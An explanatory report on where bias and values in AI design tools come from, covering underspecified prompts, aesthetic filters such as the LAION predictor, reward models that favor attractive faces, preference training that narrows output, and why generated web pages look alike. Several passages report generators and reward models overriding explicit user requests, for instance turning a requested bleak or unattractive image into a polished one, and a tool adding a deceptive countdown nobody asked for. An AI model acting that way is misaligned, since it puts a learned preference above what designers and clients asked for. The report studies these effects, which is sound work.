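# Bias and values in AI design tools, and how they depart from what designers and clients want

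## How an AI design tool makes choices nobody asked for

An AI design tool generates or edits a design from a request, usually a sentence or two in ordinary words. The design might be a web page, a poster, a photorealistic image or a view of a building. It contains hundreds of decisions about color, wording, proportion and people, and the person who wrote the request made only a few of them. Research on bias and values in these tools covers where the other decisions come from and what happens when they conflict with the designer's judgment or the client's wishes.

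An AI design tool asked for "a landing page for a dentist" produces a complete page, although the request specifies only the type of page and the trade. A landing page is the page a visitor reaches first, often from an advertisement. The request leaves open the colors, typeface and layout, and the age, sex and skin color of whoever appears in the photograph. It also leaves open whether the buttons should push visitors to book at once, compare prices or hand over an email address. The tool isn't told whether the practice treats mostly nervous patients, or already has a waiting list and needs no new ones.

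A request of this sort is an underspecified prompt. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, define underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent results remain possible. A default is whatever the tool produces where the request leaves a choice open. In this report, a bias is a consistent lean in the defaults over many requests, whether or not it does any harm. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of a wedding cake that always comes out tall, tiered and white, a style specific to one culture.

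Image generators settle such details while the picture is still forming. A diffusion model, the common type, starts from random noise and removes it step by step. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the generator's internal activity partway through. One prompt read only "capital letter a", and a typical question was what color the letter would be. By step 6 of 28, answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint had nearly reached their peak accuracy. Accuracy on colors, textures, clothing and hair kept rising well after that, which suggests that the generator fixes composition first and surface details later. Early scores could also be low because the language model failed to read information that was already present.

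Yang and colleagues tested how well models guess requirements they aren't given. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three writing tasks (explaining code, advising travelers and describing products) and left out half of them at a time. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for format requirements (70.7%) and lowest for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9%). If design works the same way, a tool will guess that a dentist's page needs a headline but miss that this particular practice needs an emergency number after six o'clock. When a developer updated the model, performance was almost twice as likely to drop sharply on unstated requirements as on stated ones. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are dated.

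Repeating a request doesn't reliably show that the tool had other options. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports an experiment with programming tasks whose descriptions left out needed detail. On 50.3% to 73.0% of one set of tasks, depending on the model and the version of the test, all ten attempts produced programs that did the same thing. A designer who generates ten pages for a dentist and gets ten blue ones may likewise assume that dental pages have to be blue.

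### Five layers

*The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2024) uses a definition from psychology, in which a value is whatever a person or group regards as having importance or worth. In design that might be honesty to users, beauty, sales, inclusion or fidelity to a culture. Johnson and Verdicchio object to the common phrase that values are "embedded" in AI. They discuss an advertisement for technical jobs, written to be neutral, that a social network showed to fewer women than men. The code contained no view about women, but other advertisers were paying more to reach young women, so the job advertisement lost auctions for their attention. The objection is a good one, and it is useful in practice because it turns attention from the code to the people around it. For the dentist's page, those people act at five layers.

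The lowest layer is the collected training data. The developer (the company or group that trains the model or builds the tool) gathers text, code and pictures in bulk, mostly from the web, and the model learns which things tend to occur together. Whatever is common on the web becomes likely in the output, which is probably why so many generated web pages are indigo. The developer chooses the sources, but the habits in them come from thousands of web designers who weren't trying to teach anyone. Outsiders can rarely inspect the data. Exceptions include Olmo 3, a family of language models with public data and public copies from each stage of training.

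The developer then filters the collection, with automatic scorers doing much of the work. Some are aesthetic predictors, models that give an image a single score for beauty. Another common filter uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) found that the CLIP filter favors "canonical modes", the most typical version of each thing. An ordinary surgery with a reclining chair, for example, fits the words "dental surgery" better than an unusual one does, so it scores higher. The experiment used synthetic pictures, so the size of the effect may differ for web photographs. The developer controls this step together with whoever built the scorer, often a different group. Outsiders can check the filtering only if the developer publishes the scorer and the cut-off.

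Next, the developer trains the generator on human preferences. People compare two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many such picks to train a reward model, which scores how much people would like a given output, and then adjusts the generator to produce outputs with higher scores. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) did this at Apple for web pages in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*. Their 21 professional designers gave feedback on generated pages in four ways: picking the better of two, writing comments, marking up a screenshot, and reworking the page in design software. Six researchers then judged the resulting pairs without knowing which page the designer had favored. They agreed with the designers' picks 49.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and preferred the reworked versions 76.1% of the time.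 Agreement on the picks was low partly because a scorer had already discarded 24 of every 32 pages, leaving only pages that were close in quality. Picks are still easier to collect, and the designers produced 1,063 of them but only 64 reworked pages.

A reward model can also give high scores to a style that its human raters do not like. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows an oily, over-rendered picture generated from a prompt for minimalism. A widely used reward model scored it high, but a person scored it low. Generators trained hard on such scores converge on one style, layout and tone. The developer chooses the raters, the question they answer and the reward model, and outsiders can see these only if the developer releases them.

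Built-in instructions are text that the developer, or a company building on the developer's model, places before the user's request. They usually take the form of a system prompt, which *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) explains takes precedence over what the user types. Most providers keep the system prompt confidential and instruct the model not to reveal it. An edit takes effect at once, without retraining; xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok several times within one week of July 2025. The dentist's request could therefore produce a different kind of page from one day to the next.

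Some built-in instructions are public. Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through skills* includes about 400 tokens (word fragments) of instructions on typography, color, motion and backgrounds. Anthropic packages such instructions as a "skill", a file that the model loads for one kind of task. According to Anthropic's *Frontend Design*, the design skill activates automatically when a user asks for an interface. In a newer version of the file, Anthropic tells the model to choose a subject, an audience and the page's single purpose itself if the brief does not specify the subject. A human designer would normally ask the client about these.

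A developer can also have software rewrite the user's request. For DALL-E 3, an image model that left Microsoft's cloud service in March 2026, a language model expanded every prompt by default, and Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes safety rules that it applied as it did so. In the forum thread *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, one user recalls adding "Do not revise my prompt", to no effect. OpenAI's *Images* still lists a field for the rewritten prompt. Programmers could read it in the data returned with the image, but someone using an ordinary app might never see it.

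Content filters check requests before generation or outputs after it, and block or change whatever breaks the developer's rules. Microsoft documents both checks. Its service returns no image for a prompt it classes as harmful, and it can also withhold a finished image and show a message that the safety system filtered it. Either check might block a dentist who wants a picture of gum surgery. The user sees the refusal but not the rule behind it. In *API Issue*, another forum thread, a programmer complains that OpenAI's programming interface rejected image requests that always succeeded in ChatGPT. This is one person's report, but if it is right, two products from the same company can apply different limits to the same request.

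### How a small lean grows

A weak pattern in the training data can dominate a model's output. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model trained on collected pages gives four possible colors for the dentist's page probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2.

Suppose a design tool gives one color a probability of 40% and three others 20% each. If it draws from these probabilities unchanged, the first color appears on 40% of pages. Text models, which write the code of a web page, often draw at a lower temperature, a setting that favors likely options. This setting raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the probabilities are squared to give 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, which add up to 0.28. The first color then appears on 0.16/0.28, or 57%, of pages.

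Preference training changes the probabilities themselves. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper behind a popular training method, derives the result that such training aims at:

new probability = old probability × exp(r/β) ÷ Z

Here r is the reward, Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one, and β is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When β is small, the reward dominates. Suppose the first color earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and β is 1. Then the first color's 0.4 becomes 0.4 × 2.718, or 1.087, while the other three still total 0.6. Its new share is 1.087 out of 1.687, or 64%. With β at 0.5, it would be 83%.

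The two effects compound, so at temperature 0.5 the model with the 64% share produces the first color 91% of the time. If four dentists in one town each sent the request, the chance that all four got that color would be about 68%, compared with less than 3% at the original 40%. No one in the example decided on this narrowing of many people's designs toward one look, which is called homogenization.

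The example gives the extra reward to the color that was already most common, and there is some reason to expect this in practice. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that human raters tend to favor answers the model was already likely to give, even among equally correct ones. But according to the same paper, the narrowing doesn't always happen, and some models' output is more varied than the material it should match.

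*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the loss of variety in 13 versions of Olmo 3, each of which answered every prompt 16 times. In story writing, the base model, which had learned from bulk text but not yet from example answers or preferences, gave the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, and the finished models gave about 2.6. Yet a judging model preferred the finished models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons, which helps explain why developers accept the narrowing. Much of the loss came before any preference training. One branch, which learned from example answers by only two other models, lost 62% of its variety at that stage, while a branch with broader examples lost 38%. The paper concludes that changing how a trained model generates its answers is not enough to restore the variety. It studied text, so page layouts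 would need a separate experiment.

### Preexisting, technical and emergent bias

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum classified the origins of such tendencies in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), long before generative tools. They define bias more narrowly than this report does, as systematic and unfair discrimination against some people in favor of others. Consistently favoring blue would not be bias by that definition, but consistently favoring one kind of face might be.

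Preexisting bias exists in society before anyone builds the system. If stock photographs mostly show men as dentists and women as assistants, a model trained on them will tend to do the same.

Technical bias comes from the limits of the method. The reward model of Wu and colleagues scores a screenshot together with a description of the page, so it registers spacing and color but not what happens after a click. A booking form that a blind patient cannot operate can score as well as one that works.

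Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from those the builders had in mind. A tool that defaults to small, pale text may do no harm on a page for software engineers, but the same default becomes a barrier when a medical practice with mostly elderly patients adopts the tool.

### Developer, designer, client and end user

Besides the developer, three parties have a stake in the page. The designer uses the tool and answers for the result. The client is the person or organization the designer works for, here the dentist, and the page should meet the client's brief. The end user is the patient who visits the page. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues, 2026) separates direct parties, who work with AI design tools, from indirect parties, who live with the consequences. The patient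 is an indirect party and has no say at any of the five layers.

Designers and clients can disagree with each other as well as with the tool. Suppose the dentist wants a countdown clock beside the booking button because it fills the calendar, and the designer refuses because the offer never expires. The clock is an example of deceptive design, or a "dark pattern", which steers users against their own interests. If the tool adds the clock unprompted, it does what the client wants and the designer thinks is unethical. Or suppose the dentist wants the same blue as every other practice because patients find it reassuring, and the designer wants something memorable. Then a blue default suits the client, while the newer Anthropic skill, which calls for "one real aesthetic risk", suits the designer. If the dentist builds the page alone, there is no designer to object to the clock or the blue.

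The tools people work with may influence what they want. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues had 18 designers pick one of ten values and develop a product idea around it with a generative tool. Efficiency was the most common pick, and the researchers took this as a sign that the tools had shaped what the designers could imagine. That is hard to establish from interviews, and one participant chose efficiency because of tight deadlines and badly allocated resources at work. The study's observations of how the designers then worked are firmer. Those who chose efficiency moved quickly to a sketch and noticed only afterwards what they had skipped, while those who chose values such as creativity or sustainability more often had to reword their prompts and reject suggestions.

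### Why every tool has defaults

A web page must have some background color, and a portrait of a dentist must have some face, even if the request specifies neither. If the tool sets no color, the browser uses its default white, which browser makers chose. Even a random choice requires someone to list the options and assign each a weight. Image generators supply a look even when the prompt gives them no usable guidance. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025) gave the image generator Midjourney terms it could not recognize, and unrelated prompts produced pictures that closely resembled one another.

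A tool could ask the dentist questions first, which would help with large matters such as the purpose of the page. But a developer would choose the questions, and few clients would answer several hundred of them. The prompt could instead spell everything out, but Yang and colleagues found that accuracy could drop by 19% as they added requirements. Newer models may handle longer lists.

Defaults are unavoidable, so it matters who sets them and whether a designer or client can see and change them. Both depend on the layer. A designer can overrule a color in one sentence, and can read and edit a published skill file. Designers and clients can't see or change a confidential system prompt or a reward model, so they can only examine its effects through an audit. An audit generates or scores many outputs under controlled conditions and counts a defined feature, such as the share of blue pages among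 200 answers to the dentist's request. It can show that a tool's outputs are skewed, but tracing the skew to a layer is harder. Karouzos and colleagues could identify the stage at which variety was lost only because the makers of Olmo 3 had published a copy of the model from every stage.

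## Models that score beauty and whose taste they learned

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a beauty filter that outsiders can study almost completely, because its maker, LAION, published the model, the picture collections selected with it and the ratings behind it, though the ratings take some searching to find. The German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann founded LAION, a non-profit, in 2021 to release open data and models. In 2022 the team behind Stable Diffusion, an early and influential image generator, used the predictor to choose training pictures. Reward models do a related job later in training and also give each picture a single score.

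### From a picture to a score

Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-AESTHETICS*, describes the predictor's task as guessing how people would answer if asked how much they like an image, from 1 to 10. The predictor doesn't work on the image directly. CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, first turns the image into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers in which similar pictures get similar lists. According to IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, a public copy of the program, the predictor then rescales the list and passes it through five layers of multiplication and addition. Neural networks normally have a non-linear step between layers, but here the programmer switched those steps off. Without them, the five layers amount to a single weighted sum:

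score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₇₆₈e₇₆₈ + b

The e's are the numbers in the embedding, the w's are weights fixed in training, and b is a constant. The same weights apply to a wedding portrait, a technical drawing and a press photograph of a flood. If film grain lowers the sum for one, it lowers it for all three, unless CLIP already represents grain in a press photograph differently from grain in the other images.

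Schuhmann also tried networks with non-linear steps. Some predicted the ratings slightly better, but he kept the linear version because its ranking of web pictures looked best to him.

LAION-5B, the collection that LAION then filtered, links to about 5.86 billion captioned web images. LAION applied the predictor to the 2.37 billion with English captions. A threshold of 4.5 kept about 1.2 billion of these, or half, so it removed far fewer images than the language rule had. A threshold of 5 kept 600 million, 6 kept 12 million, and 6.5 kept 625,000, or roughly one in 3,800 of the images with English captions.

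Stable Diffusion's makers applied the cut at 5 partway through training, according to Hugging Face's model page, *Stable Diffusion*. They trained the first version for 431,000 steps without any beauty threshold. They made the second by continuing for 515,000 steps on images that scored above 5, were large enough and probably had no watermark. They had therefore trained the generator on many plain and ugly pictures before they applied the filter. Researchers have used the much smaller 6.5 set mainly to fine-tune generators and test training methods.

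### Who supplied the ratings

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used the announcement, code, data and an unlisted video to reconstruct how Schuhmann built the predictor. The ratings cover 428,632 images from three sources. About 60% are photographs that members of dpchallenge.com, an English-language contest site, entered and judged between 2002 and 2012, with about 210 votes each. Another 34% are AI-generated images with just over one vote each. These votes came from 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active cast 87.4% of them. The remaining 6% are logos and similar images rated by 18 LAION volunteers.

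Each image counts once in training, however many people rated it, so one enthusiast's rating of a generated image carries as much weight as the average of 210 ratings of a photograph. Counted this way, 50 people supplied roughly 30% of the predictor's training data. The person who compiled the enthusiasts' ratings warned that they would lean toward "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric" and that most participants probably lived in the United States and Europe.

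Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor reflects the taste of one white, western man, because Schuhmann chose the network and the mix of data by eye. This overstates his influence, since he was choosing among models that had learned other people's preferences, and contest photographers outnumber everyone else in the data. Still, the documents show that one person's impression shaped a filter for billions of images with little to check it.

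The votes also measured different things. The enthusiasts rated a picture on its own, while contest members judged how good it was for a set theme, such as skyscapes. The researchers who collected the contest photographs in 2012 found that themes with negative feelings, such as fear, drew lower votes, and that pictures that divided the voters tended to be unconventional. Because of the second finding, they published the whole spread of votes. Schuhmann trained the predictor on averages, so a photograph that half the voters scored 9 and half scored 3 counted the same as one that everybody scored 6.

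In *COLLABORATION BETWEEN LAION AND THE STABLE HORDE*, LAION's collaborators Thoukydidis and hlky call the three datasets "limited" and announce a plan to gather more ratings through a volunteer network. Taylor and colleagues report that LAION had not released a new predictor by January 2026.

### Which captions pass

Taylor and colleagues then looked at what the filter lets through. They started from the 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5 and asked which words in the captions go with a score of 6.5 or more. Their measure was pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

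PMI(word, kept) = log [ P(word and kept) ÷ (P(word) × P(kept)) ]

PMI is the logarithm of the pass rate for images with the word, divided by the pass rate for all images. The overall rate is 625,000 in 1.2 billion, or about one in 1,900. A word whose images pass at that rate has a PMI of 0. With the customary base-2 logarithm, a PMI of 1 means that images with the word pass twice as often as images overall, and −1 means half as often.

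Of all the identity terms tested, "woman" and "women" had the highest PMI and the highest raw count, 15,706 captions. Images whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often than chance would predict. The counts for LGBTQ+ terms were very low: 102 captions with "gay", 20 with "lesbian", 9 with "transgender", 2 with "bisexual" and none with "non-binary". Images whose captions mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians passed more often than those whose captions mention Jews or Muslims. "White" and "Latino" (with its variants) had the same PMI, −0.95, but "white" appears in 9,617 of the surviving captions and "Latino" in 26.

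These captions are the alternative text that websites attach to images, and they are weak evidence of what a picture shows. An image captioned "Men's waterproof jacket" may show only a jacket, a portrait of a woman may be captioned with just her name, and "white" can describe a wall. The source of the images also matters. In the 6.5 set, 25 web domains supply about 52% of the images, and many of them are sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell work, such as DeviantArt and SmugMug. If artists upload many pictures titled "woman", the word will be associated with high scores even if the sitter's sex has no effect on the predictor's scores.

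Edited portraits avoid the caption problem. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, changed one facial attribute at a time and measured the change in the LAION score. It rose with blond hair (a correlation of 0.37), earrings (0.34) and arched eyebrows (0.32), and fell with a mustache (−0.31). All four results favor conventionally feminine faces, which supports the caption finding about women and men, although Mannering and colleagues see no clear pattern in them. Researchers can't run this test for religion or sexuality, since a face doesn't show them. For those groups, the counts are better evidence about the collection than about the predictor. For example, the word "transgender" appears nine times in the training data of a generator fine-tuned on the 6.5 set.

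### Museum objects and paintings

Taylor and colleagues also ran the predictor on 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. No African, Oceanian, Native American, Egyptian, Islamic, ancient West Asian, or Greek and Roman work scored that high. Of the 3,284 images that scored 6 or more, 3,180 came from five departments: Asian Art, Photographs, European Paintings, the American Wing, and Drawings and Prints. They describe the pattern as an "imperial gaze", in which white, western taste is the standard for good art. They attribute the Japanese prints' high scores to the West's long fascination with "eastern" aesthetics.

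The museum's departments differ in medium as well as in culture, however. The published counts allow a rough check.

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 (21%) |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 (8%) |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 (4%) |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 (0.03%) |
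| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 1 (0.01%) |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 (0.1%) |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 (0.02%) |

European sculpture and decorative arts score almost exactly the same as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. At the European rate, two images from the latter group would have reached 6. None did, but a difference of two could easily be chance. Greek and Roman art has the lowest median of all 19 departments, although it is central to the western canon. Photographs of objects such as pots and helmets seem to score badly regardless of who made the objects. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a bias toward flat, figurative pictures may explain part of their result, but based on these scores it could explain most of it.

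Where people carved, wove or cast their most important works, a filter against photographed objects still removes more of their art than it removes of Dutch or French art. In 15 of the 19 departments, more than half of the images score below 5, so they would have failed even the lower threshold that Stable Diffusion's makers used.

The second art collection, WikiArt, varies less in culture and medium. Its 81,444 images are mostly of works by western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that scored 6.5 or higher. None of 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or higher. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted French city scenes, 208 scored at least 6.5. Only one of 762 works by Picasso did, and none by Dalí or Warhol. Taylor and colleagues suggest that "photorealism" would be a more accurate name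 for what the predictor measures.

That name doesn't quite fit either. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), on an image generator from the Chinese technology company Baidu, shows anime and casual snapshots that the same predictor scored highly. Baidu blames the AI-generated pictures in the training data. A scorer that learned from contest photographs and enthusiasts' fantasy art could well favor both anime and snapshots.

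Outsiders mostly can't tell whether a current generator was trained on data selected by this filter. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it used LAION's data for early versions. For a 2024 version, Taylor and colleagues found that the company mentioned only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". The audit therefore documents how one influential filter behaves, but we can only guess whether that filter affects the newest tools.

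### Attractive faces and higher scores

The evidence on reward models is more recent. Mannering and colleagues checked the documentation of 18 open models on a popular leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had gone through some form of preference training, three had not, and the documentation for the other five was unclear on this point.

Mannering and colleagues first asked 47 people to rank 20 sets of four faces. The researchers told them that the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs of celebrities. One group ranked by image quality and the other by aesthetic preference, and then everyone rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100. The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, so that generation errors couldn't explain the rankings. Even the group judging quality tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher (p = 0.0018). The aesthetic group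 did too (p = 0.0006), and their tendency was stronger (p = 0.028 for the difference). These p-values make chance an unlikely explanation but don't measure the size of the effect. Because participants rated attractiveness after ranking, they may have given higher ratings to faces they had already favored.

A simulated leaderboard by Mannering and colleagues gives some idea of the size of the effect. It used Elo ratings, the chess system in which each win moves points from loser to winner. When generated faces with an average attractiveness of 67.9 competed against photographs with an average of 34.1, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning two comparisons in three. When the photographs were more attractive (63.5 against 53.7), the photographs led by only 12 points. The researchers selected these pairings, and they present the result as a weakness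 that leaderboards could have.

They then tested whether reward models had learned the same tendency. Starting from 100 portraits, they used an editing model to vary 40 attributes one at a time, at four strengths each, which gave 16,000 images. The reward models scored every image with the caption "a photo of a face". In four of the five models, attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any other attribute did. The exception was ImageReward, whose developers had asked raters to judge fidelity, harmlessness and the match with the text. Its milder result is consistent with the effect of wording in the human study.

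CLIP and the LAION predictor served as controls because they were thought not to have learned from human preferences. Attractiveness wasn't among the top five attributes for either. CLIP is a sound control because it learned from pictures and captions, and since developers built several of the reward models on top of it, the link with attractiveness probably arose during preference training. But the LAION predictor learned from people's ratings of how much they liked pictures, which makes it a poor control. Its result may mean that training a scorer on ratings of landscapes, logos and contest photographs has a different effect from training it on side-by-side choices between generated images.

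Editing a face can alter more than the intended attribute, so Mannering and colleagues repeated the test on unedited photographs with HPSv3, whose training data had included real pictures. In two separate collections, the score's correlation with attractiveness was 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. That is modest, but the last experiment shows that optimizing a generator for a score can greatly amplify a modest preference. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face", and a program adjusted the generator's starting noise to raise the score from HPSv2.1, another of the reward models. A separate model estimated attractiveness from 0 to 1. For the generator PixArt-α, the average over 5,000 pictures rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The HPSv2.1 score is supposed to reflect whether a picture matches its prompt, but it rose as the pictures stopped matching.

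### When the prompt asks for an unattractive picture

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested the same conflict beyond faces. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to include qualities that usually count as flaws under rating guidelines, such as harsh light, clashing colors or gloom. Image generators produced one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite. They then gave a reward model both pictures and the rewritten prompt. The correct choice was the picture that followed that prompt better, as judged by a large vision-language model that agreed closely with human raters.

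| Scorer | Correlation with attractiveness (Mannering and colleagues) | Right choices for "unattractive" prompts (Guo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.27 at most | 91% |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 85% |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 76% |
| MPS | 0.49 | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 38% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance. Difficult wording can't be the reason, because CLIP, an older and simpler model, handled the same prompts well. PickScore did as well as GPT-5-Chat, a general-purpose model used for comparison, so Guo and colleagues overgeneralize when they write that reward models as a group do very poorly. But PickScore's ratings also had one of the strongest links with attractive faces, so a scorer can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

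A second test used generated happy scenes in which only the emotion was edited. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 chose the angry version over the happy one 19% of the time. The figure was 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP, another caption-matching model without preference training, chose the version that matched the prompt 96%, 79% and 95% of the time, respectively.

Image generators trained on these scorers can pick up some of their taste. DanceFlux, a version of the Flux generator trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores, failed to make the picture fit the unattractive prompt any better in about 64% of cases. But when other developers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, its success rate didn't fall measurably. The damage seems to depend on which scorer developers use and how strongly they train the generator to raise its scores.

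Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur, grain and odd exposure, from the same contest site that supplied most of the LAION predictor's ratings. For each photograph, they used a generator to make a clean picture of the same content. Although the prompt given to HPSv3 asked for the blur or grain, it scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs from about 0 to 15. Only the clean pictures were AI-generated, so HPSv3 may be rewarding the polish of generated images as well as penalizing grain. It also gave about 10,000 paintings an average score of 5.86, lower than the average for most modern generators, and gave Munch's *The Scream* 5.23.

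How HPSv3's developers chose their data helps explain its narrowness. According to Guo and colleagues, annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify, and the developers kept only pairs on which confidence in the annotators' agreement was above 95%. This filtering removed pictures that divide people, like the ones that split the contest voters in 2012, before training began.

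### A bleak photograph for a housing charity

Suppose a housing charity wants a picture for its winter appeal. The brief asks for a worn-out older tenant in a damp room under a bare bulb, with visible grain and unflattering light. The designer types this into an image generator.

If the developer filtered the training data with something like the LAION predictor, the generator was trained on a smaller share of low-scoring pictures than the web contains. This probably affects pictures of rooms more than pictures of people. Taylor and colleagues inspected a sample of 97 scored images and found that half of those below 5.5 showed inanimate objects, while people were common in the middle range.

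Preference training could do more harm. One of Guo and colleagues' prompts asked for poor lighting, missing background detail and heavy noise, which is close to the charity's brief. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture that complied and 11.56 to a polished one that didn't. Since preference training multiplies an output's probability by exp(r/β), this gap makes the compliant picture very rare. If the tool also generates several candidates and shows the highest-scoring one first, the designer gets a dignified pensioner in a tidy kitchen. The designer will naturally blame the prompt and add stronger words. That may not help, since the PixArt-α prompt already contained the word "unattractive" and the faces still came out attractive.

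Whether the charity gets the image it wants depends on the model. Guo and colleagues found that Google's generator Nano Banana departed furthest from conventional beauty when prompted to. Mannering and colleagues had no trouble getting an unattractive face out of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.

The designer might also object that the charity's brief is wrong to ask for a humiliating picture of a poor tenant, even if the picture raises money. A tool that makes the scene prettier would then produce something closer to what the designer wants than to what the client wants. It would do this because the people whose ratings it learned from preferred pleasant pictures, which was neither the designer's concern nor the charity's.

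### One score or several

Developers have good reasons to score pictures automatically. At one second per image, a person would need about 186 years to look through LAION-5B, and much of what is on the web is clutter that no user would want a model to reproduce. Baidu calls accurate scoring of large collections a prerequisite for good training data. Its method, which is more careful than a single threshold, sorts images into 10,000 categories and draws the better-scoring ones more often within each, so that a Greek vase is compared with other vases. However, categories with higher average scores still get extra weight, so the sampling could favor sunsets over vases.

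Users seem to like the results. In Baidu's human evaluation, its generator met the standard for aesthetic design 83% of the time, second only to a newer version of Nano Banana at 91%. The test doesn't separate the effect of scoring from everything else Baidu did. Guo and colleagues accept that an average preference exists and that a tool may follow it when the user has expressed no wish. They object that it overrides explicit requests. Nano Banana does well on both conventional and deliberately unattractive pictures, which supports their position and suggests that developers don't have to sacrifice one for the other.

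Baidu compared its own beauty predictor with three others on 1,000 images that its annotators had ranked. The correlation with the annotators' ranking was 0.29 for the LAION predictor, 0.43 and 0.45 for two newer ones, and 0.74 for Baidu's. But Baidu had also trained its predictor on its own annotations. The annotators had backgrounds in art, design and photography, several at Chinese academies, and had to pass a test of aesthetic judgment. The 0.74 therefore shows how well the predictor reproduces the taste of people Baidu selected, and it may be no improvement for a designer in Lagos or Lima.

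Developers can also correct a known fault. Mannering and colleagues adjust a reward model's score S with an estimate A of how attractive the face is:

adjusted score = S + β₀A + β₁

The values of β₀ and β₁ are chosen so that the adjusted score reveals as little as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original score. For HPSv3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this adjustment cut the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The method needs a separate model of attractiveness, which has its own raters and biases, and it doesn't correct faults that nobody has looked for.

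Taylor and colleagues want developers to replace the general beauty score with several descriptive measures, such as photorealism or closeness to a particular visual culture. The contest photographs already had labels for 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure, but Schuhmann's average did not use them. Taylor and colleagues doubt that companies will be quick to make this change, because a company that admits its model suits some purposes better than others can't call it the best. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* does advertise a specific taste, presenting an "opinionated" generator designed to avoid the oversaturated "AI look". In Guo and colleagues' tests, that generator followed prompts for unattractive images better than the other Flux models.

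With a separate measure for each quality, the charity's designer could choose less polish and more grain. The dentist who types one sentence wouldn't set any of these measures, so someone at the developer would still have to decide how realistic, polished and cheerful the result should be.

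## Why generated websites look alike

Much of an image generator's style comes from the scores people gave to pictures. A language model writes a web page as code, so its designs can also reflect the names of colors and typefaces in the code it was trained on. By late 2025, many generated pages shared one look. Anthropic wrote that a model asked for a landing page without guidance would "almost always" use the typeface Inter, purple gradients on white and very little animation. devtake, a site for programmers, also lists rounded corners, faint shadows, a row of three cards with an icon on each, and an oversized headline in the "hero", the large section at the top of the page.

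### An apology for indigo buttons

The best-known explanation starts with Tailwind CSS, a library that lets programmers style a page with short class names written directly into its code. The class `bg-indigo-500` gives an element a mid-tone indigo background. Tailwind's makers used it for the buttons in Tailwind UI, their set of ready-made components. In August 2025 Tailwind's creator, Adam Wathan, posted on X to "formally apologize" for that choice, made five years earlier, because he said it had led to every AI-generated interface on earth being indigo too.

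gradientshub's *AI Color Trend*, which calls the post tongue-in-cheek, fills in the steps between. Writers of tutorials used the color in their sample buttons and login pages, open-source projects kept it as their default, and developers then trained models on all of this code. The class names make the story easy to believe. In an ordinary stylesheet, a color is often a numerical code in a separate file. With Tailwind, the word "indigo" appears beside the button it colors, so a model that learns to predict the next piece of text would see the two together again and again.

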